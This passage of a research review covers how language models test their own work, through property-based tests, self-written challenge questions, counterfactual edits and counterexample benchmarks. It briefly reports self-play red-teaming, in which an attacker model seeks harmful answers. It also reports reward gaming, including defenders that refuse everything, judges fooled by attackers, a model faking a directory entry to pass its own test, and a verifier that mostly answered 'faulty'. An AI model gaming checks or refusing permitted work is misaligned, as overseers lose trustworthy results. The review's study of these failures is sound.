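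### Agents that write the tests

Language models can now supply the property, generator and oracle that property-based testing requires. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) directed Claude Opus 4.1 to read a module's code and documentation, propose properties that the code claims to have, write and run tests, and discard false alarms before reporting a bug. The model produced 984 reports on 100 Python packages. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that the model had scored highest, and judged 56% valid. Their initial verdicts agreed only modestly, so that figure depends partly on how they resolved their disagreements. One valid report concerned a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, that sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution with no negative values.

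Naziri and colleagues extended the same agent from Python libraries to programs such as databases and compilers, using the newer models Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which matched bugs that other people also reported. Of the other 136, developers have confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest await a response.

Much of the difficulty is in writing the input generators. One function in the study averages numbers over groups of computing devices, and each device must belong to exactly one group. A random list of groups almost never meets this requirement. The agent's generator gave each device a random group label and then grouped the devices by label, so every input it produced was valid.

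Specialised fuzzers, which automatically generate many inputs and mostly check for crashes, exercised more of the code in the compilers and the PostgreSQL database than the agent did. On the two compilers, one fuzzer found 23 crashes, another found 4, and the agent found 4, with no overlap. But most of the bugs the agent found across the study produced wrong results, which a tool that checks only for crashes can't detect.

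*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bugs an agent misses, which can't be determined from bug reports on real programs. It contains 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries, with triggers so narrow that ordinary random inputs almost never reach them. The agents had to work out from the documentation which inputs to generate. When instructed to write property-based tests, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% under those instructions, but under a more open prompt it stopped after exposing a single bug. The hardest bugs differed from model to model, and the eight models in the original comparison together found nearly all of them. Jing and colleagues dropped problems that two reference models had solved completely, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on unselected problems. They also warn that success on planted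 bugs isn't evidence that a model can find naturally occurring bugs.

All of these agents tested other people's programs. A model can use the same method on a program it has just written, but if it misread the task, the mistake can carry over into the property it tests. Taking the property from documentation reduces that risk. In Naziri and colleagues' study, the documentation stated the property behind 78% of the tests.

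### Questions GPT-4 wrote for itself

When predictions are in words, a language model can write the challenges directly. In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, then a leading model, using a procedure they call Self-Challenge. They drew on the internet and earlier studies to collect 189 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. They then gave GPT-4 the questions with its own answers and the right ones, and it summarised its mistakes as 14 error patterns.

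For each pattern, GPT-4 wrote 40 new questions, ten in each of four subject areas. People recorded whether GPT-4 got each question wrong, and GPT-4 used their comments to rewrite the pattern. After two rounds, the researchers had dropped the patterns whose questions GPT-4 mostly answered correctly, leaving eight. GPT-4 then used these to write 2,400 questions on 30 topics. The researchers removed 565 that didn't fit the pattern or had no single right answer, and annotators used GPT-4's help to write reference answers for the remaining 1,835. The annotators judged 44.96% of GPT-4's own answers correct.

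Chen and colleagues conclude that language models can identify their own flaws autonomously, but in their study people found the original failures, supplied the right answers, judged the new questions and decided which patterns to keep. GPT-4 generalised from the known failures and wrote new examples of them. This usefully turned 189 failures into a much larger set of hard questions, but it is not the same as discovering an error that nobody had noticed. Attributing the 55% failure rate to the patterns would also require knowing how often GPT-4 fails on questions it writes when simply asked for hard ones.

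The patterns don't seem to reflect any special knowledge GPT-4 had of itself. Other models did worse on the same questions, with Claude 3 Sonnet at 24.47% and Llama 3 70B at 23.32%, though GPT-4 graded their answers.

Chen and colleagues say the procedure can't be fully automated, because new questions don't come with correct answers. Some of it could be automated, though. GPT-4 did worst on manipulating text (9% right) and on counting and identifying items (22%). One question asked how many words in a sentence have "e" as their third letter and end in "n". A few lines of code can answer that, so a system could test itself on many such questions without a human judge.

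### Tasks that come with their own checks

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had a model write both tasks and the programs that check them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first explored a set of software tools, such as those used by a shop's customer service desk. For each task, it then wrote an instruction, a program to check whether the instruction had been carried out, an example solution, and three examples of failure. An automatic filter kept a task only if the program accepted the solution and rejected every failure. In one analysis, 5.2% of the tasks passed the filter.

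The same model then attempted the surviving tasks and trained on its successful attempts. Its average success rate on separate, existing tasks in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Most of the gain came from web browsing, where the success rate rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. On flight bookings it rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. An earlier method, in which the model wrote tasks without exploring the tools and judged its own success without an executable check, averaged 12.9%.

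These tasks made good training material, but a good training task need not be a severe test, meaning one that a wrong prediction would probably fail. For example, "Is 2024 a leap year?", with a correct check, would be a usable training task, but a function that tests only for divisibility by 4 would pass it. A training task also has to be one that the model can sometimes complete. The filter keeps a task only if the model that wrote it also produced a working solution, and a failed attempt earns a reward of zero, so it contributes nothing to the training. A self-test, however, is meant to find the tasks that the model always fails.

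A faulty task also does different damage in training than in a self-test. When one of the researchers checked 50 attempts by hand, the full filter had eliminated cases in which the check accepted a wrong result. Many attempts still failed because of flaws in the task, such as an instruction to return "one of my latest orders" without specifying which. Such a failure only wastes an attempt in training, but it would be a false alarm in a self-test.

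### One model as attacker and target

In self-play, a model improves by competing against itself or against another model that is also learning. Several projects in 2026 used self-play to make language models refuse harmful requests. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) trains a single model as both attacker and defender. The model writes a request meant to draw out a harmful answer, then responds to it. A separate model scores the response from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. The two roles receive opposite rewards, with higher scores favoring the attacker.

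An attacker and a defender can each easily score well in training without improving. The defender can refuse everything, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains the two in alternation, adds harmless requests that the defender must answer. The attacker can rely on one attack that works on every target. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training against many different defenders made the attacker look for weaknesses specific to each one instead.

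These projects test the prediction that the model will refuse, which differs from a factual answer with a stated confidence, but a self-test can fail in the same ways. A system rewarded for each counterexample can keep producing variants of one that worked, and one rewarded for surviving challenges can stop giving definite answers.

Factual answers also need a judge. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a detector of false statements against a model that generates them. It notes that most self-play with language models has been limited to code and mathematics, where a program can verify the result. On other questions, the attacker can learn to fool the judge instead of finding a real error.

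### Unusual challenges and ordinary use

A search that looks hard enough for failures may find them in places where nobody ever uses the system. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their altered images are unlikely to occur naturally, but argue that they expose flaws in what the model has learned. How much a flaw matters in ordinary use depends on how often the system meets inputs of that kind as well as how often it fails on them:

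| Kind of input | Share of ordinary use | Failure rate | Errors per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9 |
| Common | 1 in 5 | 5% | 10,000 |

An adversarial search will probably find the rare kind of case first, because nearly every attempt on it produces an error, even though the common kind causes about 1,100 times as many errors in total. For the same reason, GPT-4's score of 44.96% on questions selected for defeating it doesn't estimate its accuracy on the questions people usually ask.

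Training on unusual inputs can also improve accuracy on ordinary ones. Training on gradient-sign images reduced the error rate of one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks on normal handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Miyato and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they had only 100 labelled digits and many unlabelled ones. They trained networks to give the same answer before and after a small change to the image. The error rate on normal digits was 6.81% when they chose the changes at random and 1.36% when they chose the changes that most affected the model's output. The directions in which a model is most sensitive therefore seem to matter for ordinary accuracy too, at least for simple images.

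Sometimes an ordinary fault shows up only on an unusual input. Naziri and colleagues tested cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs and shows little of how it has interpreted its schedule. One test had to exceed one of cronie's built-in limits to reveal how the program was reading a line.

An input that is rare in one setting can be common in another, because an attacker can send it on purpose or a new application can make it routine. A leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by four works for current dates, but it wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. A program that used it to count the days in a 99-year lease signed in 2026 would count one day too many.

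## Counterfactual challenges and whether a model knows its own decision boundary

A tester can also challenge a prediction by changing one part of a case the model has already answered. Researchers call two kinds of these edits "counterfactual". The first kind changes the right answer, to test whether the model's answer changes too. The second kind is an edit the model predicts would have changed its answer, which tests the model's self-knowledge.

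Suppose a bank lends only to people whose debt repayments take up at most 40% of their income. A language model that screens applications approves an applicant who earns $4,000 a month and would have repayments of $1,500. Nobody has noticed that the model's actual cutoff is 45%.

| Monthly repayments | Share of income | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 37.5% | approve | approve |
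| $1,700 | 42.5% | decline | approve |
| $1,900 | 47.5% | decline | decline |

A tester can check the model's decision by raising the repayments to $1,700. The model still approves the application when it should decline it, so this is a counterexample. The tester can check the model's self-knowledge by asking what repayments would have made it decline. If it answers $1,700, it has applied the bank's rule correctly but mispredicted itself, which the tester can discover by submitting that application in a fresh context. If it answers $1,900, it has predicted itself correctly, but this test doesn't reveal that it wrongly approves the application at $1,700.

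The two tests need different oracles. A loan decision is right if it matches the bank's rule, while a prediction about the model's answer is right if it matches the answer the model actually gives. For this applicant, the model's answer changes at $1,800, which is its decision boundary, and the bank's changes at $1,600, so all the model's errors lie between those two amounts.

### Mapping every answer a model gives

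A self-generated counterfactual explanation is an edit to the input that a model says would have changed its answer. It is valid if the edit does change the answer, and minimal if no smaller edit would. "I would have declined at $4,000" is valid here but gives little idea of where the decision boundary is.

Validity is easy to check, but checking minimality requires knowing the smallest edit that works, and ordinary text has too many possible edits to try. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using three datasets small enough to test a model on every possible case. The heart disease data cover 1,936 patients, one for each combination of 11 ages, two sexes, 8 blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels. The income data cover 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the house price data cover 1,600 combinations of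 floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Every question has two possible answers, such as an income above or below $50,000.

Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, answered every question, which gave the researchers each model's complete decision boundary. The accuracy of these answers didn't matter, because the test was whether a model could predict its own. The researchers then asked each model to revise each case so that the model would give the opposite answer. They checked whether each revision was valid by looking up the answer the model had given to the revised case in a separate session.

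They measured the size of an edit by Gower's distance, which averages the change in each feature as a share of that feature's range:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

Here z is the original case, z′ the revised one and p the number of features. The excess distance is how much further the model went than it needed to:

$$\mathrm{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z^{*})$$

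where z* is the closest case that gets the opposite answer. Houses in the data have one to five bedrooms, so removing three bedrooms is a distance of (3/4)/4 = 0.1875. If removing one would have been enough, at a distance of 0.0625, the excess is 0.125. An excess of 1 would span the whole dataset.

The researchers made the request in two ways. A plain request asked only for a revision that would change the answer. A second prompt asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate the distance. The averages over the seven models were:

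| Data | Valid, plain request | Excess distance | Valid, smallest edit | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 36.3% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 19.6% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 0.02 |

With the plain request, the models' edits almost always changed their answer but were larger than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one it would price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When the models were asked for the smallest edit, their edits were usually too small to change the answer. Across all three datasets, they found a smallest edit that worked 2.9% of the time with the plain request and 14.9% of the time when asked for the smallest edit.

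If a model's edits were aimed just past its boundary and overshot as often as they fell short, about half of them would change its answer. All three averages are well below half, so the models tended to make edits that were too small. On the house prices, about three in five of the successful edits were the smallest possible. This fits the researchers' explanation that such small edits succeed mainly when the original case is already close to the boundary. Excess distance is measured only for valid edits, so it doesn't show how far short the others fell.

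### Other explanations for the failures

A model could locate its boundary correctly and still fail this test if the boundary moved between sessions. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings, with random sampling turned on. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under all 50 wordings. They ran this check on only one model and one dataset.

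A model might also fail because it can't calculate the distances. The researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were right 98% to 100% of the time, and the other four were right 58% to 72% of the time. Poor arithmetic may explain some of the weaker models' failures. But o3 was right every time, and its smallest edits changed its answer in only 32% to 50% of cases, depending on the dataset.

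A sample of 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B suggests another cause. The model considered what makes houses expensive in general but didn't try to predict its own answer about the revised house. The researchers then gave it a six-step procedure that required it to predict its answer for at least five candidate edits. Validity on the house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the predictions were often wrong.

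### Leaving the first answer in the conversation

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on a wider range of tasks, including loan decisions, film reviews and school mathematics. They checked each edit twice, once in a fresh context and once with the original answer and the request for the edit still in the conversation.

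In one example, a Llama model correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a parcel. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. When given the revised problem in a fresh context, the model answered 26, so it had failed to predict its own answer. That answer was also wrong, because the correct one was 22.

When the researchers simply asked for a revised mathematics problem, at most 13% of any model's edits produced the target answer in a fresh context. With the earlier conversation in view, the figure rose from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small 24B and from 6% to 85% for Gemma 2 27B, probably because the conversation contains the target number, which the model can repeat without solving the problem. The low scores in a fresh context also don't measure self-knowledge alone, since a model that makes arithmetic mistakes will miss the target even if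 it understands how it usually answers. When the prompt asked models to identify the parts of the problem behind their answer before revising the problem, Mistral Small 24B's score in a fresh context rose to more than 70%, while the other six models scored 10% or less.

The earlier conversation could also lower validity. It cut Llama 3.3 70B's validity from 90% to 77% and Gemma 2 27B's from 84% to 67% with the simpler request, on yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and medical treatment. A check inside the original conversation can therefore make validity look too high or too low.

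### Self-knowledge in later studies

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on film reviews and pairs of sentences, using ten models from the 2024 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each doubling of a model's size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, while the smallest here had 1 billion. The task also demands less precision than choosing a blood pressure, because changing "terrible" to "great" in a review will usually cross the boundary wherever it is. When the researchers first asked a model to identify the evidence behind its answer, its edits became smaller but changed the answer less often, the same trade-off that appeared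 in the tabular data.

The evidence on frontier models of 2026 is less direct. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pushback. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. With the same questions in view, the models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones, though the data can't rule out a small improvement. The study measured rates over many questions, so it doesn't show how well a model can locate its boundary around a single case.

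*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models have some self-knowledge. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered questions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. They made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they saw the explanation. This reduction was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger when the explanation came from the model itself than when it came from another model that had given the same answer.

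Even so, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women switched places, it swerved into the men. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found that explanations help, but that how much they help depends on how researchers construct the second case.

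These results are compatible with a model being wrong about where its decision boundary lies. A model can correctly say that a patient's age mattered, which helps someone else predict its next answer, without identifying the age at which its answer would change.

### Training a model to predict its own answers

Ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in another session. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built training data for this skill by editing prompts and recording how the model's answers changed. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that returned random whole numbers from 2 to 11, and reported the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match what they did. When an investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared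 in only 1 of 30 attempts.

Models trained to predict the effects of such edits improved on new behaviors, on prompts from a different source, and on questions with a planted hint. Earlier training had mostly used planted hints, and its gains could be narrow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

Training can also change the behavior that a model is learning to predict. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether its answer would change if a hint or other cue were removed, using labels based on its behavior before the training. They also penalized changes in its other answers. Some answers changed anyway, and where the old and new behavior differed, the model's predictions matched the new behavior 63% to 82% of the time, depending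 on the task. Without the penalty, the predictions matched the old behavior better. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behavior, and the models improved only at the kinds of prediction they were trained on, so a general ability to predict their own answers remains unproven.

### How much running the challenges helps

A self-test can run each edit and check the model's answer instead of relying on the model's predictions about itself. In the loan example, only repayments between $1,600 and $1,800 reveal the error. Edits to $1,550 and $3,100 miss it because the model correctly approves the first and correctly declines the second.

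If the model predicted that it would decline at $1,550, running the edit shows at once that it was wrong. Running the $3,100 edit gives no such warning, because the model declines as predicted. To find out how far that edit overshot, the tester has to run amounts in between. The tester can start from $1,500, where the model approves, and $3,100, where it declines, and repeatedly try the midpoint:

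| Run | Repayments | Model's answer | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,300 | decline | $1,500 and $2,300 |
| 2 | $1,900 | decline | $1,500 and $1,900 |
| 3 | $1,700 | approve | $1,700 and $1,900 |
| 4 | $1,800 | approve | $1,800 and $1,900 |

Four runs locate the boundary to within $100. The search needs only one edit that goes too far, and the models in the 2025 experiments reliably produced such edits when given the plain request. The search works if the answer changes only once between the two ends. When an edit changes several features, the search finds a point where the answer changes, but there may be a closer one in another direction.

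A failed prediction can also point to an error before anyone consults the bank's rule. If the model predicts that it would decline at $1,700 because that breaks the rule, and then approves that application in a fresh context, one of its two judgments must be wrong. The tester can send that application to the oracle first. The mismatch is weaker evidence of an error if the model named $1,700 only because the tester asked it to name an amount.

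Testing edited inputs can find the model's boundary, but showing that the boundary should be at $1,600 requires the bank's rule or another oracle. The tests also cover only the edits someone proposes. A tester who changed only the numbers in Gemma's function would have seen the same kind of mistake repeatedly without learning that the names caused it. A model that hasn't identified such names as an influence on its answers has little reason to try changing them, and starting in a fresh context doesn't supply the idea.

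## How well models find counterexamples and use them

A counterexample is usually much easier to check than to find. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. No exception was known until 1966, when a computer search by Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone with a calculator can confirm in a minute.

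Counterexamples to programs are also easier to check than to find. Checking a proposed counterexample takes little more than running the program on it, but to find one, a tester may have to choose among all possible lists of 200,000 numbers, when only a few kinds of list make the program fail.

### Why solving a problem isn't enough

Someone who knows the full leap-year rule can see immediately that 1900 will break a function that tests only for divisibility by 4, because both rules fit on one line. For a harder problem, the correct and incorrect programs can each run to a hundred lines and take different approaches. The correct program gives the right output for any input, but it doesn't show which inputs will make the incorrect one fail. To find such an input, the tester has to work out what the incorrect program assumes and build a valid input that violates that assumption.

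Sinha and colleagues measured this difference in February 2025 with a benchmark called REFUTE. It contains 324 wrong programs that people submitted to contests on the website Codeforces. The researchers favored programs that had passed all the official tests before another contestant broke them, and dropped any that randomly generated inputs could break within a minute. The model was given the problem and the wrong program, and had to write a script that printed a counterexample.

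The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for at most 8.9% of the programs under these conditions. The researchers didn't have it solve the problems, but they estimated from its contest rating that it could solve about 49% of them. When the models were also given a correct program, o3-mini's success rate rose only from 8.6% to 9.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 5.8% to 4.6%.

A correct program was more useful as part of a search. In one experiment, the models wrote generators of random inputs, and a script ran the wrong program and a correct one on each input until their outputs differed. DeepSeek-V3 found counterexamples to 15.1% of the wrong programs this way, but only 4.0% when it had to write the correct program itself, using a slow but simple method. Across the models, about 35% of these unaided searches ended in a false counterexample, mostly because the model's own "correct"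 program was wrong. A model testing its own wrong program faces the same difficulty, because it has already failed to solve the problem once.

### Writing a test that exposes a fault

About a year later, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, tested 12 newer models on 173 faulty programs that language models had written for contest problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests for its problem. The model had to write a single test, made up of an input and the output that a correct program should give. The researchers scored the tests on four criteria, which the leap-year function can illustrate:

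| Criterion | A test that meets it | Average over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | 1996, expecting "not a leap year" | 86.4% |
| Valid input, right expected output | 1996, expecting "leap year" | 78.1% |
| Valid input that makes the faulty program fail | 1900, expecting "leap year" | 63.8% |
| The same, with the right expected output | 1900, expecting "not a leap year" | 61.3% |

Only a test that meets the last criterion exposes the fault. The other 38.7% of tests failed for different reasons. The input was invalid in 13.6%, the faulty program handled the input correctly in 22.6%, and the model found a revealing input but expected the wrong output in only 2.5%. So the most common difficulty was working out where the program would fail.

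The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, exposed 79.8% of the faults. Its failures had a different main cause, invalid inputs, which occurred in 15.6% of cases. In only 4.6% was the input valid but failed to expose the fault. Invalid inputs are the easier problem to fix, because a script can reject them and prompt the model again.

How well a model solved the problems did not reliably predict how well it exposed faults in wrong solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.1% of the problems from scratch and exposed 68.8% of the faults, while Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% and exposed 79.8%.

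These figures come from trials in which the researchers told the model that the program was faulty. A system testing its own work doesn't know whether it contains a fault, so in a second set of trials the model first had to decide whether the program was correct. The average success rate fell to 49.9%, and Opus 4.6's to 75.1%. In more than half of the failures, the model had accepted the faulty program as correct. When told that such a program was faulty, models exposed the fault about a third of the time, so some of the misses came from not suspecting a fault. The trials don't show how often a model would suspect a correct program, because every program was faulty.

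### Newer models and harder programs

The scores of 9% on REFUTE and 80% on VIBEPASS don't show how much models have improved, because the two studies tested different models on different programs. Human programmers wrote most of REFUTE's programs, and the researchers chose them to be hard to break, whereas some VIBEPASS programs fail nine out of ten official tests. Better models and easier programs could each account for part of the difference.

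A model's success rate depends heavily on which faulty programs it is given. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, exposed 65% of the faults in VIBEPASS. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on UOJ-Bench, a benchmark of faulty submissions to another contest website. It broke 29% of the easier programs and 20% of the harder ones, which had passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them.

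On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 77% of the easier programs and 67% of the harder ones without being able to run any code. The harder programs resemble the ones in REFUTE that passed all the official tests but that people had still broken. The two best models of early 2025 broke only about 4% of those. Better models probably explain much of the difference between 4% and 67%, but finding out how much would require testing the same model on both sets.

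Like VIBEPASS, UOJ-Bench contains only faulty programs, so Deng and colleagues assembled 900 programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests, a third of them correct. On the harder problems, Opus 4.8 found counterexamples for 87.6% of the faulty programs, but it correctly judged whether a program was faulty in only 82.4% of all cases. These figures imply that it called more than a quarter of the correct programs faulty. Checking its counterexamples would catch those false alarms, because no valid input can make a correct program fail.

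Training can also make a smaller model much better at finding counterexamples. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke 16% of the faulty programs in the two benchmarks with a single reply, 41% when it could run code, and 63% after Deng and colleagues trained it. In an early run, they rewarded the model only for a correct verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could score well by usually answering "faulty", and it almost stopped running code. The final reward gave only 0.05 out of 1 for correctly calling a program faulty, 0.75 for an input that broke it, and the rest for smaller steps, such as producing a valid input. If the program was correct, the model got the full reward for accepting it, because there was no counterexample to find.

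### Test suites that trigger a fault without detecting it

Programmers ask models for general test suites more often than for a counterexample to one program. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied how well such suites catch faults in 6,066 faulty Python programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They distinguished between triggering a fault, when a test's input makes the program behave wrongly, and detecting it, when the test also reports the behavior as wrong.

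The researchers repeatedly built suites from a large pool of model-written tests, each of which matched the whole pool on one of three standard measures. Statement coverage counts the lines of code the tests run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes they reach at each decision in the code. Mutation testing makes small deliberate changes to the program and counts how many of them alter a test's result. On average, the suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%.

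The weakness was in the expected outputs, which often matched the faulty program's output. Models are more likely to make this mistake when they see the faulty code, an effect that *On the risk of coding before testing* also studies. So Hamidi and colleagues had models write new expected outputs from only the task description and the inputs that reveal the fault. In the best case, detection rose from 1% to 28.6%, but the average gain was under 7 percentage points. The gain appeared only in suites chosen by mutation testing, which is odd because better expected outputs should help the other suites too.

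These rates apply to hard faults. The researchers first dropped every fault that at least a quarter of the tests triggered, then kept only the hardest remaining fault from each model on each task. They had found most faults in model-written code easy to catch, so the detection rate over all faults would be much higher.

In VIBEPASS, by contrast, models rarely got the expected output wrong once they had found an input that exposed the bug. Those models knew the program was faulty and were trying to make it fail, and contest problems specify their outputs exactly. A self-test that asks for an input to break a particular program is more like VIBEPASS than one that only asks for good tests, which is more like the study of general test suites.

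Tests with high code coverage can still miss a fault. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that tests with nearly equal coverage detected faults at very different rates. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a test that Claude wrote for a bug in Mockito, a Java testing library. The test checked only comparisons with an empty value, which the faulty program already handled correctly.

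Finding an input that exposes a bug and predicting the correct output for it are distinct enough skills that a model can be trained on each separately. The method in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) keeps a bug-exposing input even when the model predicted the wrong output for it, and trains the model to correct the output.

### Using a counterexample to repair a program

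In the second part of their study, Bansal and colleagues told models that a program was faulty and asked them to repair it. In some attempts the model had no test, and in others it first wrote its own or received one from the earlier experiment. The repair had to pass every official test.

| Help with the repair | Average over 11 models | Cases where both tests exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 58.6% | 63.9% |
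| The model's own test | 51.8% | 64.2% |
| A supplied test | 55.9% | 57.8% |

When a model's own test exposed the fault, the repair succeeded more often than with a supplied test that also exposed it, but hardly more often than with no test. The overall fall in the success rate from 58.6% to 51.8% must therefore come mainly from tests that missed the fault. About 55% of the self-written tests exposed it. If those tests made no difference to the repair, the others lowered the success rate of the repairs that used them by about 15 percentage points.

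The effect varied between models. Three Gemini models accounted for about three quarters of the net fall in the average. GPT-5.2 was unaffected, and GPT-5-mini improved from 45.2% to 52.9%.

The experiment doesn't measure the main benefit of a counterexample in a self-test, which is showing that the answer is wrong. Every model already had this information, even without a test. A model with this information can also discard the program and start again. The same 11 models solved an average of 60.4% of the problems from scratch, about as many as they repaired without a test. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing repair methods with a fresh attempt, since a complicated repair loop may add nothing.

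A wrong test can also lead a model to break a correct program. In an example from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a model was asked for a program that lists the contents of a directory. It first wrote a test that wrongly required the list to include the directory's own name. It then wrote a correct program, which failed that test. To satisfy the test, the model added a fake entry to the list, which broke the program. Of the 291 repairs that the method kept, 11 made a program worse on the benchmark's own tests, and most of those 11 improved its score on the model's tests.

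Even a true counterexample can still allow a bad repair, such as the hasty leap-year fix that handles 1900 but fails on 2000. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives a similar example from SymPy, a Python mathematics library. Three tests reproduce the same bug, but only one is strict enough to push the repair toward the bug's cause.

The details of a failure can help more than the fact that it occurred. In one case from *ExecCritic* (2026), a model working on Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, first changed an unrelated part of the code. A generated test then showed a garbled type name in the output, which led the model to the file that split the name incorrectly.

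A system can also use tests to decide which repairs to accept. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) reports that tests written by Qwen3-8B, a small model, let through 24% of wrong repairs, while tests written by a separate writer let through 7%. Both writers used the same prompt, but smaller models wrote fewer valid tests.

Feedback from a model trained to find counterexamples looks more promising. Deng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B attempt the problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, with at most 50 submissions per problem. Its expected score was 385 points when it revised its programs using their trained model's feedback, and 335 when it had only the official judge's feedback, which shows whether a program failed but not the input that broke it. The threshold for a gold medal was between the two scores. This was a single contest, though, and because the feedback came from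 a second model, the result doesn't show that GPT-OSS-120B could have found the faults itself.

### Learning to disprove mathematical claims

In mathematics, a proof checker can take the place of the correct program. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to find counterexamples and prove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The main obstacle was a shortage of practice problems, because mathematical libraries mostly contain true statements.

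Their solution was to remove a condition from a proven theorem. Consider the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Its conditions are H₁, that x is greater than 2, and H₂, that x is prime, and its conclusion C is that x is odd. Without H₁, the claim becomes "every prime number is odd", and the task is to find an x that satisfies

$$H_2(x) \wedge \neg C(x)$$

The answer is 2, which is prime and not odd.

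Removing a condition doesn't always make a theorem false. "Every even number greater than 10 has an even square" remains true without "greater than 10", so a problem asking for a counterexample would have no answer. The researchers reduced such cases by using Lean to identify conditions that the original proof never used, but a proof can use a condition that the theorem doesn't need. They produced about 575,000 candidate problems from 322,000 theorems.

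One model, based on Qwen3 8B, proposes a counterexample, and another, based on DeepSeek-Prover-v2 7B, writes the proof. Lean checks it, and both models then train on their successes. At first the models solve few hard problems, so there is little to learn from. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for a property that every counterexample must have. It must violate the condition that they removed, because otherwise the original theorem would apply and the conclusion would be true. The reward for a proposed counterexample x* is

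$$r = 0.8\,\mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{Lean accepts a proof of } H_2(x^*) \wedge \neg C(x^*)\bigr] + 0.2\,\mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{Lean accepts a proof of } \neg H_1(x^*)\bigr]$$

where 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, a proposal of 4 earns nothing, since 4 is greater than 2 and isn't prime. A proposal of 1 earns 0.2, because it is not greater than 2 but isn't prime either. The correct answer, 2, earns the full reward of 1.

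A wrong proposal can still be rewarded, because Lean only checks a proof that some counterexample exists. If the first model proposes 9 and the second ignores it and writes a proof using 2, Lean accepts the proof and the first model is rewarded for 9. Li and colleagues report that their proof-writing model often ignored the proposal.

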